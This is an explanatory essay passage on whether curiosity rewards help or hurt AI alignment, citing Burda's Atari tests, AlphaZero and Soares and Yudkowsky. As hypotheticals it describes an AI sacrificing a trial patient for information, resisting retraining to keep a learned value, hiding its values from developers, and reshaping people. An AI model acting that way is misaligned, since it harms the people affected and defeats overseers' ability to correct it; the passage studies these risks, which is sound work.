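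### Curiosity among other values

Experiments with small agents give some support to mixing curiosity with other aims. In the nine-room maze, the reward for reaching the goal gave an agent something to pursue besides novelty. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward to the game score without tuning its weight, and this helped in four of the games. But they left open how best to combine the two, and curiosity is simpler to combine with a score than with a concern for people.

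If an AI maximizes a weighted sum of goals, a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. Imagine an AI running a drug trial in which half the patients receive a placebo. The results already show that the drug saves lives, so an AI whose only goal was to help the patients would give it to everyone. Suppose this AI's objective also rewards information about how the untreated disease develops, with a bit worth 0.01 and a life worth 100, and that one patient would die if the trial continued. The AI would stop the trial if continuing yielded 5,000 bits, worth 50, but would continue it for 20,000 bits, worth 200. With a smaller weight on curiosity, it would take more information to outweigh a life, but enough information still would. A firm rule against harming patients would prevent this tradeoff, but designers would then depend on getting the rule right.

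This conflict would matter less if designers could leave curiosity out, but a half-trained agent may need a curiosity reward to become capable. The same reward could then leave the agent with a taste for discovery that competes with its care for people. On this view, which is nearly the reverse of Musk's proposal, curiosity is useful for building a powerful AI but harmful to its alignment (the match between its aims and what people want).

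Designers might remove the curiosity reward once the AI is clever enough to manage without it. AlphaZero's success at chess suggests that this could work, since it was rewarded only for the result of the game but still learned when its queen was worth protecting. A capable AI that wanted to cure a disease could likewise see that it needed to read a dull textbook. However, removing the reward would not necessarily remove a value that the AI had already acquired. If it had come to prize discovery, it would have a reason to resist further training that might change this. The timing would therefore matter, and developers would need a way to check the AI's values before it became capable enough to hide them.

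Building an AI with no taste for novelty could also be a mistake. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect this, since engineers able to instil all the other values could probably add the last one. But the example shows why a good future might need something like curiosity, even if curiosity is not enough to make it good.

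They also doubt that an AI's values would stay separate, each shaping its own share of the world. Many people who want to preserve nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI with something like curiosity and a wish to preserve living things might keep humanity but alter people to suit its other preferences. A small amount of care for people would then protect them less than its weight among the AI's values suggests, because curiosity could influence what the AI counted as caring for them.

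One way around this is to build an AI whose goal is to do what people mean, including what they would want if they were wiser and knew more, instead of giving it a list of values. People's love of discovery would then count for as much as they wanted it to. Soares and Yudkowsky think this may be possible in principle, but they see no realistic way to do it with today's training methods.
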